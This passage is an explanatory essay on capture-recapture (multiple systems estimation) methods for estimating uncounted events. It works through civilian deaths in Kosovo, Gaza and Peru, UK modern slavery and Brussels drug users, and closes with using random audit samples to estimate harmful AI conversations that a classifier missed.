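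Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this problem affects every such estimate. They split the probability of the data into two parts. The first describes how the recorded events divide among the combinations of lists, and it does not depend on the unknown total. The second describes how many events the lists recorded altogether. It depends on two unknowns, the total and the share that the lists missed, but there is only one number to estimate them from, here 265. A total of 530 with half missed predicts 265 recorded assaults, and so does a total of 2,650 with 90% missed.

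An estimate therefore needs a rule, called the *identifying assumption*, for converting the pattern among recorded events into the share missing from all lists. Here, a model is *identifiable* if knowing the exact proportion of recorded events in each combination of lists would leave only one possible value for the missing share. Fixing the three-way interaction at zero, or at any other number, makes the model identifiable. Models with different rules can fit the recorded data identically but give totals that are arbitrarily far apart, and collecting more data of the same kind does not make those totals converge.

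Statisticians have long known that the data cannot test this assumption. Stephen Fienberg, who set out the log-linear approach in 1972, wrote of extending the model to unobserved individuals, "We have no way of checking this assumption." Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues object that analysts since then have rarely defended the assumption, or even stated it separately from the rest of the model. They conclude that analysts should not publish an estimate unless they can defend its identifying assumption from knowledge of how the lists came about.

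This rule is severe, because an organisation that withholds its estimate will usually still publish its raw count, and many readers will assume that count is complete. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues call the situation unsatisfactory and ask for new assumptions that people can defend. But they are right that a bad estimate is not necessarily better than a raw count, since the estimate can exceed the true total by any amount, while an accurate count of real events cannot exceed it.

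The usual assumption also becomes harder to defend as the number of lists grows. With two lists, it means that the lists are independent, and with three, that two odds ratios are equal. With four, it means that the ratio between two odds ratios equals the ratio between two others. Few people who know how a charity or a police force works could say whether that is plausible, or whether one ratio is more likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 times the other.

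### Four lists of deaths in Kosovo

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues apply their argument to civilian deaths in the Kosovo war between 20 March and 22 June 1999. Three of the four lists came from separate refugee interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The fourth came from exhumation reports for the international war crimes tribunal. Together the lists contained 4,400 deaths. A 2002 analysis had assumed no highest-order interaction among the four lists. Under that assumption, the saturated model gives an estimate of 16,941 deaths, with a 95% range of 5,304 to 28,579.

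Their preferred, simpler assumption is that the Bar Association and Human Rights Watch lists are independent of each other, whatever the relations among the other lists. Both organisations interviewed in similar areas, and neither made an overt effort to seek out or avoid witnesses who had already spoken to somebody else. The two lists have 1,528 and 685 deaths and share 108, so the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,691, with a range of 8,074 to 11,308. This estimate does not use the other lists, although together they contain more than half of the 4,400 known deaths.

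The higher figure is 75% above the lower one, and the difference comes from the assumption. A Bayesian version of the analysis, which combines the data with a prior guess about the total, narrows the gap, with estimates of 14,071 and 9,359.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues then ask what would happen if their own assumption were wrong. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly on the basis of reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely than others to reach the Bar Association too. They repeat the calculation for several strengths of dependence, shown here as odds ratios between the two lists:

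| Odds ratio | Estimated deaths | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |

To reach 16,941, the odds ratio would have to be nearly 2. They consider that a lot of dependence and treat it as a reason to doubt the higher estimate. This seems a little hasty, since differences between street and home assaults alone produced an odds ratio of 3.3 in the earlier two-list example. Two studies with other data don't settle the question either. One estimated 8,000 deaths and the other 12,000, with a range of 5,500 to 18,300. The table is still more useful than any single figure, because someone who knows how the interviewers worked can debate whether an odds ratio of 1.4 is plausible and see how it would change the total.

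### Why a good fit does not settle the matter

Analysts often fit several log-linear models and keep the one with the best score on the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). Both scores improve with a closer fit but include a penalty for extra terms. For the three assault lists, the model in which all the lists are independent has the best score on both criteria. It reproduces each of the seven counts to within three assaults, and adding two-way terms improves the fit too little to offset the penalty. Its estimate is 428 with a standard error of about 30, compared with 505 and 133 for the saturated model.

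Using fewer terms gives a smaller standard error. Fienberg advised using as few as the data allow for this reason, but warned that too few would bias the estimate. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer to keep all the two-way terms and accept the wider range. The counts can provide evidence against dropping a two-way term, but with 265 assaults that evidence is weak, and real dependence can go undetected. The counts provide no evidence about the three-way term, so the models that give 385, 505 and 745 would fit equally well by any measure.

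Agreement between the estimates from different pairs of lists proves little for the same reason. In this example, the three two-list estimates are 431, 425 and 391, which are fairly close, but all three are too low if every pair of lists overlaps more than it would by chance.

The choice of model can change the estimated total substantially, as it did in a survey of people who inject drugs in Brussels. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) used three lists from early 2019 in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*. One list came from a field study that recruited people through their acquaintances, one from two treatment centres and one from a crisis centre with a night shelter. Together, the lists included 306 people. Eight log-linear models gave totals between 370 and 880. The model with the best scores gave 688, and the saturated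 model, with a slightly worse AIC, gave 880.

In this case, the data do show some dependence. Treating the field study and the shelter as independent lists gives an estimate of 272 people, fewer than the three lists had already found. These two lists must overlap more than chance would produce, but the estimate does not show how much more.

Sun and colleagues also simulated 6,000 sets of lists based on the Brussels counts and measured *interval coverage*, meaning how often a stated range contains the true total. Since the true total depends on the untestable assumption, they tried every possible value of it. The 95% range from the model with the best BIC contained the true total at most about 80% of the time, even at the most favorable value, and coverage dropped quickly at other values. Calculating the range without accounting for how the model was chosen makes the result look more certain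 than it is.

### Latent class models

A latent class model stratifies events when the lists don't record which stratum each event belongs to. It assumes that events fall into a few unrecorded classes and that the lists are independent within each class. It uses only the overlaps between lists to estimate the size of each class and the probability that an event in that class appears on each list. It doesn't account for referrals, which make lists dependent even within a class.

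Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that such a model is identifiable only if the number of lists is at least twice the number of classes. Two classes need at least four lists, and three lists allow only one class, which means assuming that the lists are independent. Having as many independent proportions in the data as unknowns in the model does not guarantee identifiability. With four lists and three classes, there are 14 of each, but the missing share can still take more than one value.

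Their proof uses a counterexample that is easy to check numerically. A hypothetical city has 7,000 assaults, of which 6,000 have a 40% chance of being on each of three lists and 1,000 have an 80% chance. A second city has 8,000 assaults, half with a 20% chance and half with a 60% chance. In both cities, the expected counts are 896 assaults on all three lists, 704 on each pair but not the third, and 896 on each list alone. The lists miss 1,304 assaults in the first city and 2,304 in the second, but nobody could use the lists to tell the cities apart.

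The totals in this example differ by only a seventh, and the catch probabilities are the same on every list, which is very unlikely with real lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues note that ruling out such cases might allow a weaker condition. For now, models with more classes than their rule allows have no guarantee of being identifiable, including a Bayesian version from 2016 that permits many classes. Such a model will still produce an estimate, but part of it may come from the prior, and more data need not correct it. Even when the model is identifiable, nobody has stated its identifying assumption about the missing events in terms an analyst could defend.

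### Chao's lower bound

If the exact total is out of reach, a minimum may not be. The statistician Anne Chao published a lower bound in 1987 that allows every event to have its own catch probability. It uses only the number of events on exactly one list, f1, and on exactly two, f2. For three lists:

hidden count ≥ f1² / (3 × f2)

With t lists, the 3 becomes 2t / (t − 1), which approaches 2 as t grows. The idea is that events on only one list were nearly missed, so they resemble the missed events more than events on every list do. If all events were equally likely to be caught, the hidden count would equal the bound. If some are harder to catch than others, the hidden count is higher than the bound. A closely related method, Chao1, estimates how many kinds of thing are missing instead of how many events.

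Each of the two imaginary cities has 2,688 assaults on exactly one list and 2,112 on exactly two, so the lower bound on the hidden count is 2,688² / (3 × 2,112), or about 1,140. The total is therefore at least 6,836, which is true of both cities. In the three lists of assaults kept by the police, hospitals and charity, 190 assaults are on exactly one list and 65 on exactly two, which gives at least 185 hidden assaults and a total of at least 450.

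The formula for this minimum assumes that a given event is equally likely to appear on each list. When one list catches much more than the others, the result can exceed the true number even if nothing else is wrong. The police list is nearly twice as long as the charity's, so 450 may be slightly too high as a minimum. As with a two-list estimate, missed matches and lists that tend to omit each other's cases also raise the result.

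### Adjusting for recorded characteristics

When records include details such as age, sex and place, analysts can use them to explain some of the dependence between lists. Das, Kennedy and Jewell, in *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size*, assume that two lists are independent among events with the same recorded characteristics. This extends stratification to characteristics too numerous or too finely graded for separate strata.

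The calculation gives each recorded event a weight. In the earlier example of street and home assaults, each of two lists includes 60% of street assaults and 10% of home assaults. At least one list includes 84% of street assaults but only 19% of home assaults. Each recorded street assault therefore represents 1 / 0.84 = 1.19 assaults, and each recorded home assault represents 1 / 0.19 = 5.26. With these weights, the 420 recorded street assaults represent 500 assaults, as do the 95 recorded home assaults. When there are many characteristics, a machine-learning model predicts the chances of an event being on each list and on both, and the weights are calculated from those predictions.

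The method is called "doubly robust" because the main errors in these predictions enter the result multiplied together, so two errors of 10% might contribute about 1%. An analyst can get some of the predictions badly wrong and still do well if the others are good. This does not protect against lists that are dependent for reasons nobody recorded. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* extends the approach to records with gaps in these details.

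Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024), in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, weaken the assumption by using the remaining lists. Two lists need to be independent only among events that are on none of the other lists and, again, have the same characteristics. This is enough because all the hidden events are in that group. If characteristics are ignored, the calculation for the police and hospital lists uses only assaults unknown to the charity, and gives 90 × 60 / 30 = 180 hidden assaults. The two lists are visibly dependent among the charity's own cases, but this doesn't affect the estimate.

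They tested the approach on killings and disappearances in Peru's internal armed conflict between 1980 and 2000, for which seven lists name 24,692 victims. First they merged the lists into three and assumed no highest-order interaction among victims of the same age, sex and location. The estimate was 30.7 million victims, more than the population of Peru in 1980. The formula divides by the estimated probability of certain combinations of lists, which was close to zero for some kinds of victim.

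The usual remedy is to set a minimum for the probabilities, but the estimated total then depends heavily on that minimum. A minimum of 1% gave 121,733 victims, 4% gave 69,970, and 10% gave 52,215. With the weaker assumption, applied to the lists of the truth commission and the public defender's office, a minimum of 1% gave 67,177 victims, with a range of 50,287 to 84,067. The estimates settled near 68,000 as the minimum rose.

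Dulce Rubio and Kennedy point out that this agrees with much of the earlier work, including the truth commission's own estimate of about 69,000. The stability is an improvement, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the earlier estimates used largely the same lists and another reanalysis produced an estimate of 48,000. They also went on to use a floor of 4% for the three-list model, which was the floor that had matched the earlier results.

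### Setting a limit on dependence

Sun and colleagues estimate a range of totals instead of a single one. The analyst limits how strong the dependence between lists could be, for example by limiting the three-way interaction, and the method returns all the totals compatible with that limit and with chance. For Brussels, where the saturated model gives 880 people, allowing the interaction to vary by a factor of about 2 either way would give 593 to 1,455 if the counts were exact. With chance included, the range is 404 to 3,494. A second calculation, which has a firmer mathematical guarantee, finds no upper limit.

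The other option is to limit the odds ratio between each pair of lists, which is easier to judge from knowledge of the organisations. If each pair of the three assault lists has an odds ratio between 1 and 2, the total is between 431 and 607, before allowing for chance. In Brussels, Sun and colleagues had reason to expect positive dependence, because treatment centres and needle exchanges had picked the first participants in the field study. Odds ratios between 1 and 10 give a range of 454 to 1,284 people.

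A tighter limit of 3 narrows the range to between 425 and 617, but this is mostly a warning sign, because the counts, taken at face value, do not allow every odds ratio to be between 1 and 3. The odds ratio between the field study and the treatment centres is at least 1 only if there are at least 553 people, and with that many, the odds ratio between the field study and the shelter is already 5.1. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, limits that contradicted the data in this way produced ranges that missed the true total too often. An analyst should therefore check that the limits are compatible with the counts before trusting a narrow range.

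## How the estimates compare with independent evidence

The overlaps between lists can't show whether an estimate's identifying assumption is right, so the best check is a count or survey that doesn't use the lists. Such checks are rare because people mostly use capture-recapture where nobody can count directly. In Gaza, however, a household survey appeared about a year after an estimate based on three lists. For modern slavery in the UK, statisticians have instead tested the method on groups whose size they already knew. In Peru, they have mostly reanalysed the same lists and disagreed about the results.

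### Deaths in Gaza

*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, The Lancet, 2025) estimated how many people died of injuries in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. The researchers used three lists of deaths. The first came from hospital records held by Gaza's Ministry of Health. The second came from an online form for reporting deaths, which the ministry opened on 1 January 2024 after the usual registration system had broken down. The NZ Herald reports that the form asked for each person's name, age, national ID number and place of death. The researchers compiled the third list by hand from obituaries on social media. Jamaluddine told reporters that they kept only deaths that relatives, hospitals or morgues had confirmed (Al-Monitor, 2025).

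The lists had few names in common, which suggested that many deaths were on none of them. The team fitted several models, each allowing for dependence between different lists, and averaged the results. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* (Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues, 2019), which shares an author with the Gaza study, had used a similar method on a much smaller scale. Its three lists named 69 people killed up to the end of February 2019, and its eight models gave estimates of 1 to 16 unlisted deaths. The model with the most weight (53%) gave 5, while the model that gave 16 had a weight of 18%. The weighted average was 6, with a 95% range of 2 to 31. Averaging allows for doubt about which pairs of lists are dependent, but not about the three-way interaction, which all eight models leave out.

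For Gaza, the average was 64,260 deaths, with a 95% range of 55,298 to 78,525. The ministry had reported 37,877 deaths for the same period, 41% below the estimate. The Lancet's media release, reproduced in Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*, wrongly described the estimate as 41% higher than the ministry's count. It was 70% higher (64,260 / 37,877 = 1.70). The same mistake appeared in newspaper articles, including the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025), which gave the correct comparison in its first sentence and the wrong one three paragraphs later.

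Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) published the survey in The Lancet Global Health as *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*. Interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Each respondent first listed everyone who had lived in the household on 6 October 2023, then said what had happened to each person. This order made it harder to add cousins from other households, whose deaths several families might otherwise have reported. Of the 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently. The researchers weighted the sample to match Gaza's pre-war population and estimated 75,200 violent deaths.

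| | End of period | Estimate | 95% range | Ministry's count | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three lists | 30 June 2024 | 64,260 | 55,298 to 78,525 | 37,877 | 59% |
| Household survey | 5 January 2025 | 75,200 | 63,600 to 86,800 | 49,090 | 65% |

The estimates cover different periods, so comparing the shares of deaths that the ministry recorded is more useful than comparing the totals. If the ministry recorded 65% of deaths up to June 2024, the same share as in the survey, there were about 58,000 deaths by then. That is a tenth below the list-based estimate of 64,260 and well inside its range. Converting the survey's whole range in the same way gives 49,000 to 67,000 deaths, so the survey supports the list-based estimate but not the upper part of its range.

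The increases between the two end dates fit less well. The ministry's count rose by 11,213, while the estimates rose by only 10,940. Taken literally, these figures mean that the ministry recorded more deaths in those six months than occurred. The ministry may have been catching up on earlier deaths, or the first estimate may be somewhat high or the second somewhat low. The ranges are wide enough for chance to explain the difference.

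The survey is a strong check because it needs no record linkage and no assumption about how lists depend on each other, but it has its own weaknesses. Interviewers could not enter areas where about a fifth of the population remained, so people displaced from those areas had to represent those who had stayed. Spagat and colleagues calculate that higher mortality in those areas could raise their estimate by 7% to 27%. The estimate may also be too low because it counts as alive an estimated 12,200 people whose relatives described them as missing. However, one team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100. The researchers found no sign of bad data and attribute the team's high count to where it worked, which included heavily attacked areas.

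Both methods could also miss the same deaths. When a whole household dies, nobody is left to answer the interviewer, and there may be no close relative to fill in the ministry's form or post an obituary. The two estimates could therefore agree and still both be too low.

Spagat and colleagues see the agreement as support for both methods, but they criticise the earlier estimate because two of its three lists came from the ministry, so it was not independent of the official figures. This could bias the result in either direction. For example, a family that knows a hospital has recorded a death has less reason to fill in the form, which would reduce the overlap between lists and raise the estimate. They also point out that the 95% ranges of the plausible models ran from 47,457 to 88,332. The survey makes the extremes of that span less likely, but it doesn't show which of the models near the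 middle described the lists correctly.

The survey also suggests that the ministry missed deaths among women, children and people over 64 at roughly the same rate as other deaths. These groups made up 56.2% of violent deaths in the survey and 54.0% in the ministry's records, although the ministry's total was about a third too low. Its records may still have been less complete in some districts or months than in others.

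Other estimates of Gaza's mortality may not provide independent confirmation. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) modelled the war's effect on life expectancy, which required an estimate of the share of deaths the ministry had recorded. For that share, it drew on earlier studies, including the one by Jamaluddine and colleagues, so any agreement between the two is partly due to this reliance.

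### Victims of modern slavery in the UK

The UK's National Crime Agency counted 2,744 potential victims of human trafficking in 2013, called "potential" because officials had not formally assessed every case. In *Modern Slavery*, Silverman (2014), then chief scientific adviser to the UK Home Office, used the overlaps between the agency's sources to estimate how many victims it did not know about. He grouped the sources into five lists: the police (including the crime agency itself), non-governmental organisations (NGOs), local authorities, other government bodies and the general public. Only 221 of the 2,744 people were on more than one list.

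The NGO list has 567 people, the police list has 1,169, and they share 68. The two-list estimate is therefore 567 × 1,169 / 68, or about 9,750. Other pairs of lists from the same table give very different answers:

| Pair of lists | People on both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|
| NGOs and local authorities | 18 | 2,961 |
| Police and local authorities | 21 | 5,233 |
| NGOs and police | 68 | 9,747 |
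| Police and government bodies | 81 | 11,647 |
| NGOs and government bodies | 25 | 18,303 |
| Police and general public | 11 | 35,708 |

The spread is much too large to be due to chance, so at least some of the pairs must be dependent. Silverman suggests several reasons. Local authorities refer people to NGOs and the police, especially children, whose consent they do not need. Some NGOs are reluctant to share information with the government. Reports from the public often lack detail, which may be why so few of them match entries on other lists. If some matches were missed for this reason, the last estimate in the table is too high even if the public and the police find victims independently.

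To allow for this, Silverman used a log-linear model. He first assumed that the lists were independent, then added dependence between one pair at a time, each time choosing the pair that most improved the AIC. The final model included dependence between six of the ten possible pairs and no three-way interactions. The estimate was 11,313 people, with a 95% range of 9,918 to 13,046, which he rounded to 10,000 to 13,000. He called the findings tentative because the assumptions were hard to verify. The estimate nevertheless became part of the government's strategy leading up to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

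Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) argued in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that the range was far too narrow. They examined the version of the analysis in *Modern slavery in the UK* (Bales, Hesketh and Silverman, 2015), whose range did not account for how the model had been chosen.

To test Silverman's procedure, researchers fitted a model with all ten pairs to a very slightly adjusted version of the UK data, then generated 10,000 artificial data sets from it. The true number of hidden victims in this model was 8,432. Silverman's procedure estimated 12,193 on average, and its 95% range contained the true number only 39% of the time. Keeping all ten pairs gave an average of 8,807 and a range that contained the true number 94% of the time. But on the real data, this safer approach gives a range of 6,155 to 20,761 victims, which is too wide for a government to learn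 much about the scale of the problem.

The result also depends on leaving out three-way interactions. Whitehead and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with all the two-way and three-way terms and removing those that did not improve the AIC score. They estimated 5,552 victims, with a range of 4,407 to 7,485, which does not overlap with Silverman's range. They found a similar conflict in the Netherlands, where two analyses gave estimates of 17,812 and 7,840 victims for 2014, again with ranges that do not overlap.

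Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Their critics replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020). According to this reply, the defenders objected that the critique would "disqualify the entire field of statistical modelling" and thought the simulation should have started from a model in which the four pairs that Silverman left out were independent.

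The point about the simulation is partly valid, because a procedure that drops weak terms will do better if those terms are zero. But nobody knows that they are, and a range should be reliable without that knowledge. The rejoinder also cites a simulation by Chan, Silverman and Vincent, two of whom had a stake in the method, in which the uncorrected ranges contained the true value only 61% of the time. Their correction, which accounts for the choice of model, raised the figure to 90% in one example and widened the UK range to between 9,300 and 14,300.

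That addresses much of the first problem but not the three-way interactions. The rejoinder reports that the model with 5,552 victims has a better AIC than Silverman's but a worse BIC, so the usual scores give no clear reason to prefer either. Silverman later acknowledged in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a small minority of the candidate models lead to quite different totals, and that another way of choosing a model might select one of them.

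Binette and Steorts found that even the corrected range was sensitive to small changes. It ran from about 10,000 to 15,000 with one threshold for adding a pair to the model, but up to 30,000 with a very slightly stricter one. Adding or removing a few recorded victims could have a similar effect, and they concluded that the narrow range seemed to be a fluke. In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended not repeating the method, partly because of changes in the data sources and problems with the statistical model.

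### Tests on lists of known size

Without an independent count of victims, analysts can still test the method by treating a single list as the whole population, which statisticians call an internal consistency test. For example, the UK's local authority list has 94 people, 40 of whom are also on at least one other list. Analysts can estimate the total from how those 40 people are spread over the other lists, then compare the estimate with 94.

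Silverman's table has enough detail to try a simple version by hand. For each list in the first column below, the estimate uses the two other lists that have the most people in common with it:

| List treated as the population | True size | Found by the two other lists | Found by both | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 1,169 | 81 and 68 | 5 | 1,102 |
| Government bodies | 807 | 81 and 25 | 5 | 405 |
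| NGOs | 567 | 68 and 25 | 5 | 340 |
| Local authorities | 94 | 21 and 18 | 2 | 189 |

Only the estimate for the police list is close, and with five matches that may be luck. The next two are 40% to 50% too low, and the last is twice the true number.

Binette and Steorts ran the test with more sophisticated methods on 11 lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia. Depending on the method, between 60% and 90% of the 95% ranges contained the true size. The best method was developed from Silverman's approach and includes the correction for choosing a model. Its estimates were about 16% too low on average, while those of a latent class model were about 40% too low. Assuming that all the lists were independent worked about as well as most of the alternatives, with 88% of ranges containing the true size.

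They call these results highly encouraging, partly because the lower end of the range was almost always below the true size. That seems generous, because even excluding one Dutch list that had no overlaps to work from, the estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about two. There are also so few lists that the difference between 80% and 90% is only about one list.

The test has a more basic limitation, which Binette and Steorts acknowledge. Everyone in these test populations is on a list, so some organisation has already found them. Victims whom nobody has found may be much harder to reach, for example because their captors keep them away from all outsiders. A method could pass every internal test and still badly underestimate how many of these victims there are. But the test populations are small and have few overlaps, so the method may do better on a full data set.

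Whitehead and colleagues prefer tracking the number of recorded victims over time to estimating the total, allowing for known changes in how agencies look for victims. That avoids a spurious total, but the trend will be wrong if the share of victims who get recorded changes for unknown reasons. The UK has not ruled out estimating the total. In a more recent review for the country's anti-slavery commissioner, the Rights Lab considers multiple systems estimation alongside surveys and newer methods.

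### Killings in Peru

Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated in 2003 that 69,280 people had died or disappeared in the country's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000, with a 95% range of 61,007 to 77,552. The estimate was nearly three times the number of victims known by name. The commission also concluded that the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgent group, had killed more people than the state had.

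The second conclusion was harder to support than the first. Most of the known killings by the Shining Path were reported only in testimony to the commission, so there was little overlap between lists on which to base an estimate. The commission therefore estimated the Shining Path's killings indirectly. It pooled killings by different perpetrators, estimated the combined total and subtracted the part it attributed to other perpetrators.

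Subtracting one uncertain estimate from another increases the relative error. Suppose there were 60,000 deaths in total, give or take 8,000, and other groups were responsible for 35,000 of them, give or take 4,000. If the two errors are independent, the remainder is 25,000, give or take about 9,000. The margin of error is 36% of the remainder, compared with 13% of the total. Pooling can also introduce bias, because killings by insurgents and by soldiers had different chances of being recorded on each list.

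Silvio Rendon estimated the Shining Path's killings directly in *Capturing correctly* (2019). He estimated about 48,000 deaths in total and concluded that the state had killed more people than the Shining Path. Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, who had both worked on the commission's estimate, rejected his analysis in *Reality and risk* (2019) and defended the decision to pool the data. In a separate reanalysis with David Sulmont, they added a large register of victims that had not existed in 2003. Their cautious estimate was 58,234 deaths and their less cautious one was 65,958. They again found that the Shining Path had killed more people than the armed forces.

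The additional register adds new evidence to the original analysis and makes a total as low as 48,000 less likely. But Manrique-Vallier and Ball were defending their own earlier work, and they reused most of the lists. None of these studies provides an outside check like the household survey in Gaza.

### Why the Gaza estimate fared better

The Gaza estimate had some advantages over the UK one. A death is easier to define than a case of modern slavery, and names, ages and ID numbers help match records. The UK lists contain people whom different agencies suspected of being victims, and some reports from the public had too little detail to match with other records.

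The Gaza estimate also relied less on extrapolation. The Gaza lists included at least the 28,257 deaths for which the researchers knew the person's age and sex, or 44% of the estimated total, while the UK lists included 24% of the UK total. If the true number of unlisted cases were half the estimated number, the Gaza total would fall by at most 28% and the UK total by 38%.

The stated ranges differed more than these figures suggest. The Gaza range was 36% as wide as its estimate and came from averaging models that gave different results. The UK range was only 28% as wide as its estimate, although the UK lists held a smaller share of the total and the model relied on 221 overlaps across ten pairs of lists. A UK estimate of 11,000 victims with a range of 6,000 to 21,000 would have been much easier to defend, though it would still have assumed no three-way interactions.

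Peru's total has also been more stable than its breakdown by perpetrator. The reanalyses change the total by up to a third, but they reach the opposite conclusion about who killed more people, because so few of the Shining Path's killings were on more than one list. A total that seems sound can therefore come with unreliable figures for subgroups, which may be the figures people most want.

These comparisons suggest what to look for in an estimate, but one successful outside check can't show which of Gaza's advantages mattered most. Finding out would take many more cases in which researchers know the true total, such as experiments that record everything an AI agent does and then hide part of the record.

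## Checking a random sample of the cases nobody flagged

A social media platform or an AI developer usually stores all its posts or conversations, including those nobody flagged. It can draw a random sample of the unflagged ones, have people read them and count how many are harmful. People who study war deaths don't have this option and must work with whatever lists exist.

Suppose an AI developer has 100,000 conversations. A classifier flags 500 of them, and reviewers find that 400 of the 500 are harmful. The reviewers then read 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged conversations, chosen at random, and find 6 harmful ones. That is 0.3%, which implies that the classifier missed about 300 harmful conversations. The total number of harmful conversations is then about 700, and the classifier caught about 57% of them.

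Because the reviewers found only 6 harmful conversations, the 95% range for the number missed is roughly 110 to 650, so the catch rate could be from 38% to 78%. But the estimate doesn't depend on why the classifier missed a conversation. Comparing the classifier's flags with users' complaints would give too low a total if both tend to miss the same subtle conversations. A random sample is as likely to include a subtle conversation as an obvious one, though the reviewers still have to recognise the harm.

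### Anchor streams

Epidemiologists use the same idea to count cases of disease. Robert Lyles of Emory University and his colleagues call it an *anchor stream* design. It uses two lists of cases. The first can be unrepresentative in any way, but the second, the anchor stream, comes from a random sample of the whole population. Being on the first list doesn't affect a person's chance of being sampled, so the design guarantees the independence between lists that two-list estimates usually have to assume.

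Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, applied the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospital reports had identified 64 patients whose cancer had come back. Registry staff reviewed the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which were among the 64. These numbers allow three estimates:

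| Method | Estimated recurrences | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 159.5 | 113 to 206 |
| Chapman's two-list formula | 159 | 120 to 263 |
| Known recurrences plus an estimate of the rest | 161.5 | 130 to 204 |

The last method starts with the 64 known recurrences and estimates how many the hospitals missed among the other 965 patients. The random sample included 188 of those patients, with 19 recurrences among them, so the estimate is 19 × 965 / 188 = 97.5. This method gives the narrowest range because it only estimates the missed recurrences. The conversation example uses the same calculation, with 400 known cases and an estimate for the rest.

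Reviewers can disagree even when they follow the same rules. The hospitals' list originally contained 67 recurrences that staff had confirmed under the same protocol. Fifteen of those patients were in the random sample, and the second review found no recurrence in three of them. Doerfler and colleagues counted the three as non-cases. Counting them as recurrences would raise the estimate only to about 166. But the stated range was calculated as if the reviews were error-free, so disagreement over three of 15 patients suggests that it is somewhat too narrow.

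An anchor stream also works alongside several existing lists. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) merges the lists into one, and the method works however they depend on each other. A developer could combine classifier flags, user complaints and staff reports this way. The paper also allows for false entries on the merged list, by using the entries that fall into the random sample to estimate what share of the list is genuine.

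*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for an anchor stream. Researchers must draw the sample after the first list has closed, so that neither affects the other, and they must be able to link results to individuals. Nearly everyone they select must be reachable and agree to take part. The test must also be accurate, although later versions relax this. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) allows for errors in both streams. In its simulations with fairly accurate tests, the ranges were typically about 20% narrower than those from the random sample alone.

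For an AI developer, the condition about unreachable people is probably the hardest to meet. If users who ask for help with a crime delete their conversations the same day, a sample drawn a week later will miss many of those conversations.

### The cost of rare harms

The precision of a random check depends mostly on how many harmful conversations it finds. Finding 6 gives a range that runs from about a third of the estimate to more than twice the estimate, and a range of plus or minus 25% requires about 60. The number of conversations people must read therefore grows in proportion as harms get rarer:

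| Share of unflagged conversations that are harmful | Reviews needed to find about 6 | Reviews needed for a range of ±25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.03% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.003% | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

One person who reviews a conversation a minute needs about a week for 2,000 conversations and about 20 years for two million. The larger samples also require a pool of far more than 100,000 conversations. The rarest harms, such as help with building a weapon, may be the ones a developer most wants to count.

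Reviewers can save some effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious. Suppose the classifier gives each unflagged conversation a risk score, and 9,500 score fairly high while the other 90,000 score low. The reviewers read 1,000 from each group, chosen at random, and find 22 harmful conversations in the first and one in the second. Each harmful conversation found in the first group represents 9.5 conversations and the one in the second represents 90, so the estimated number of harmful conversations that were not flagged is 22 × 9.5 + 1 × 90 = 299.

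The reviewers have now found 23 harmful conversations instead of 6 with the same amount of reading. But the standard error only falls from about 120 to about 99, because the estimate depends heavily on the one harmful conversation found in the low-scoring group. If they had found none in that group, the estimate would be 209, and if they had found two, it would be 389. Reading only the high-scoring group would be worse, since the estimate would leave out all harmful conversations with low scores.

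### Moderation logs and prevalence

Moderation logs are filled by user reports and automatic flags, which both miss some harms more than others. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how the image-sharing platform Pinterest deals with this. They note that some people don't report content they were looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. The number of automatic flags also changes whenever a company adjusts its filter, even if the content stays the same.

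Pinterest therefore estimates *prevalence*, which Dobi and colleagues define as the share of views that go to content violating a policy. A post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one view, and a post nobody saw doesn't count. This measures users' exposure well, but it doesn't measure how many violating posts the filters missed. To estimate that, an analyst would have to give every post equal weight.

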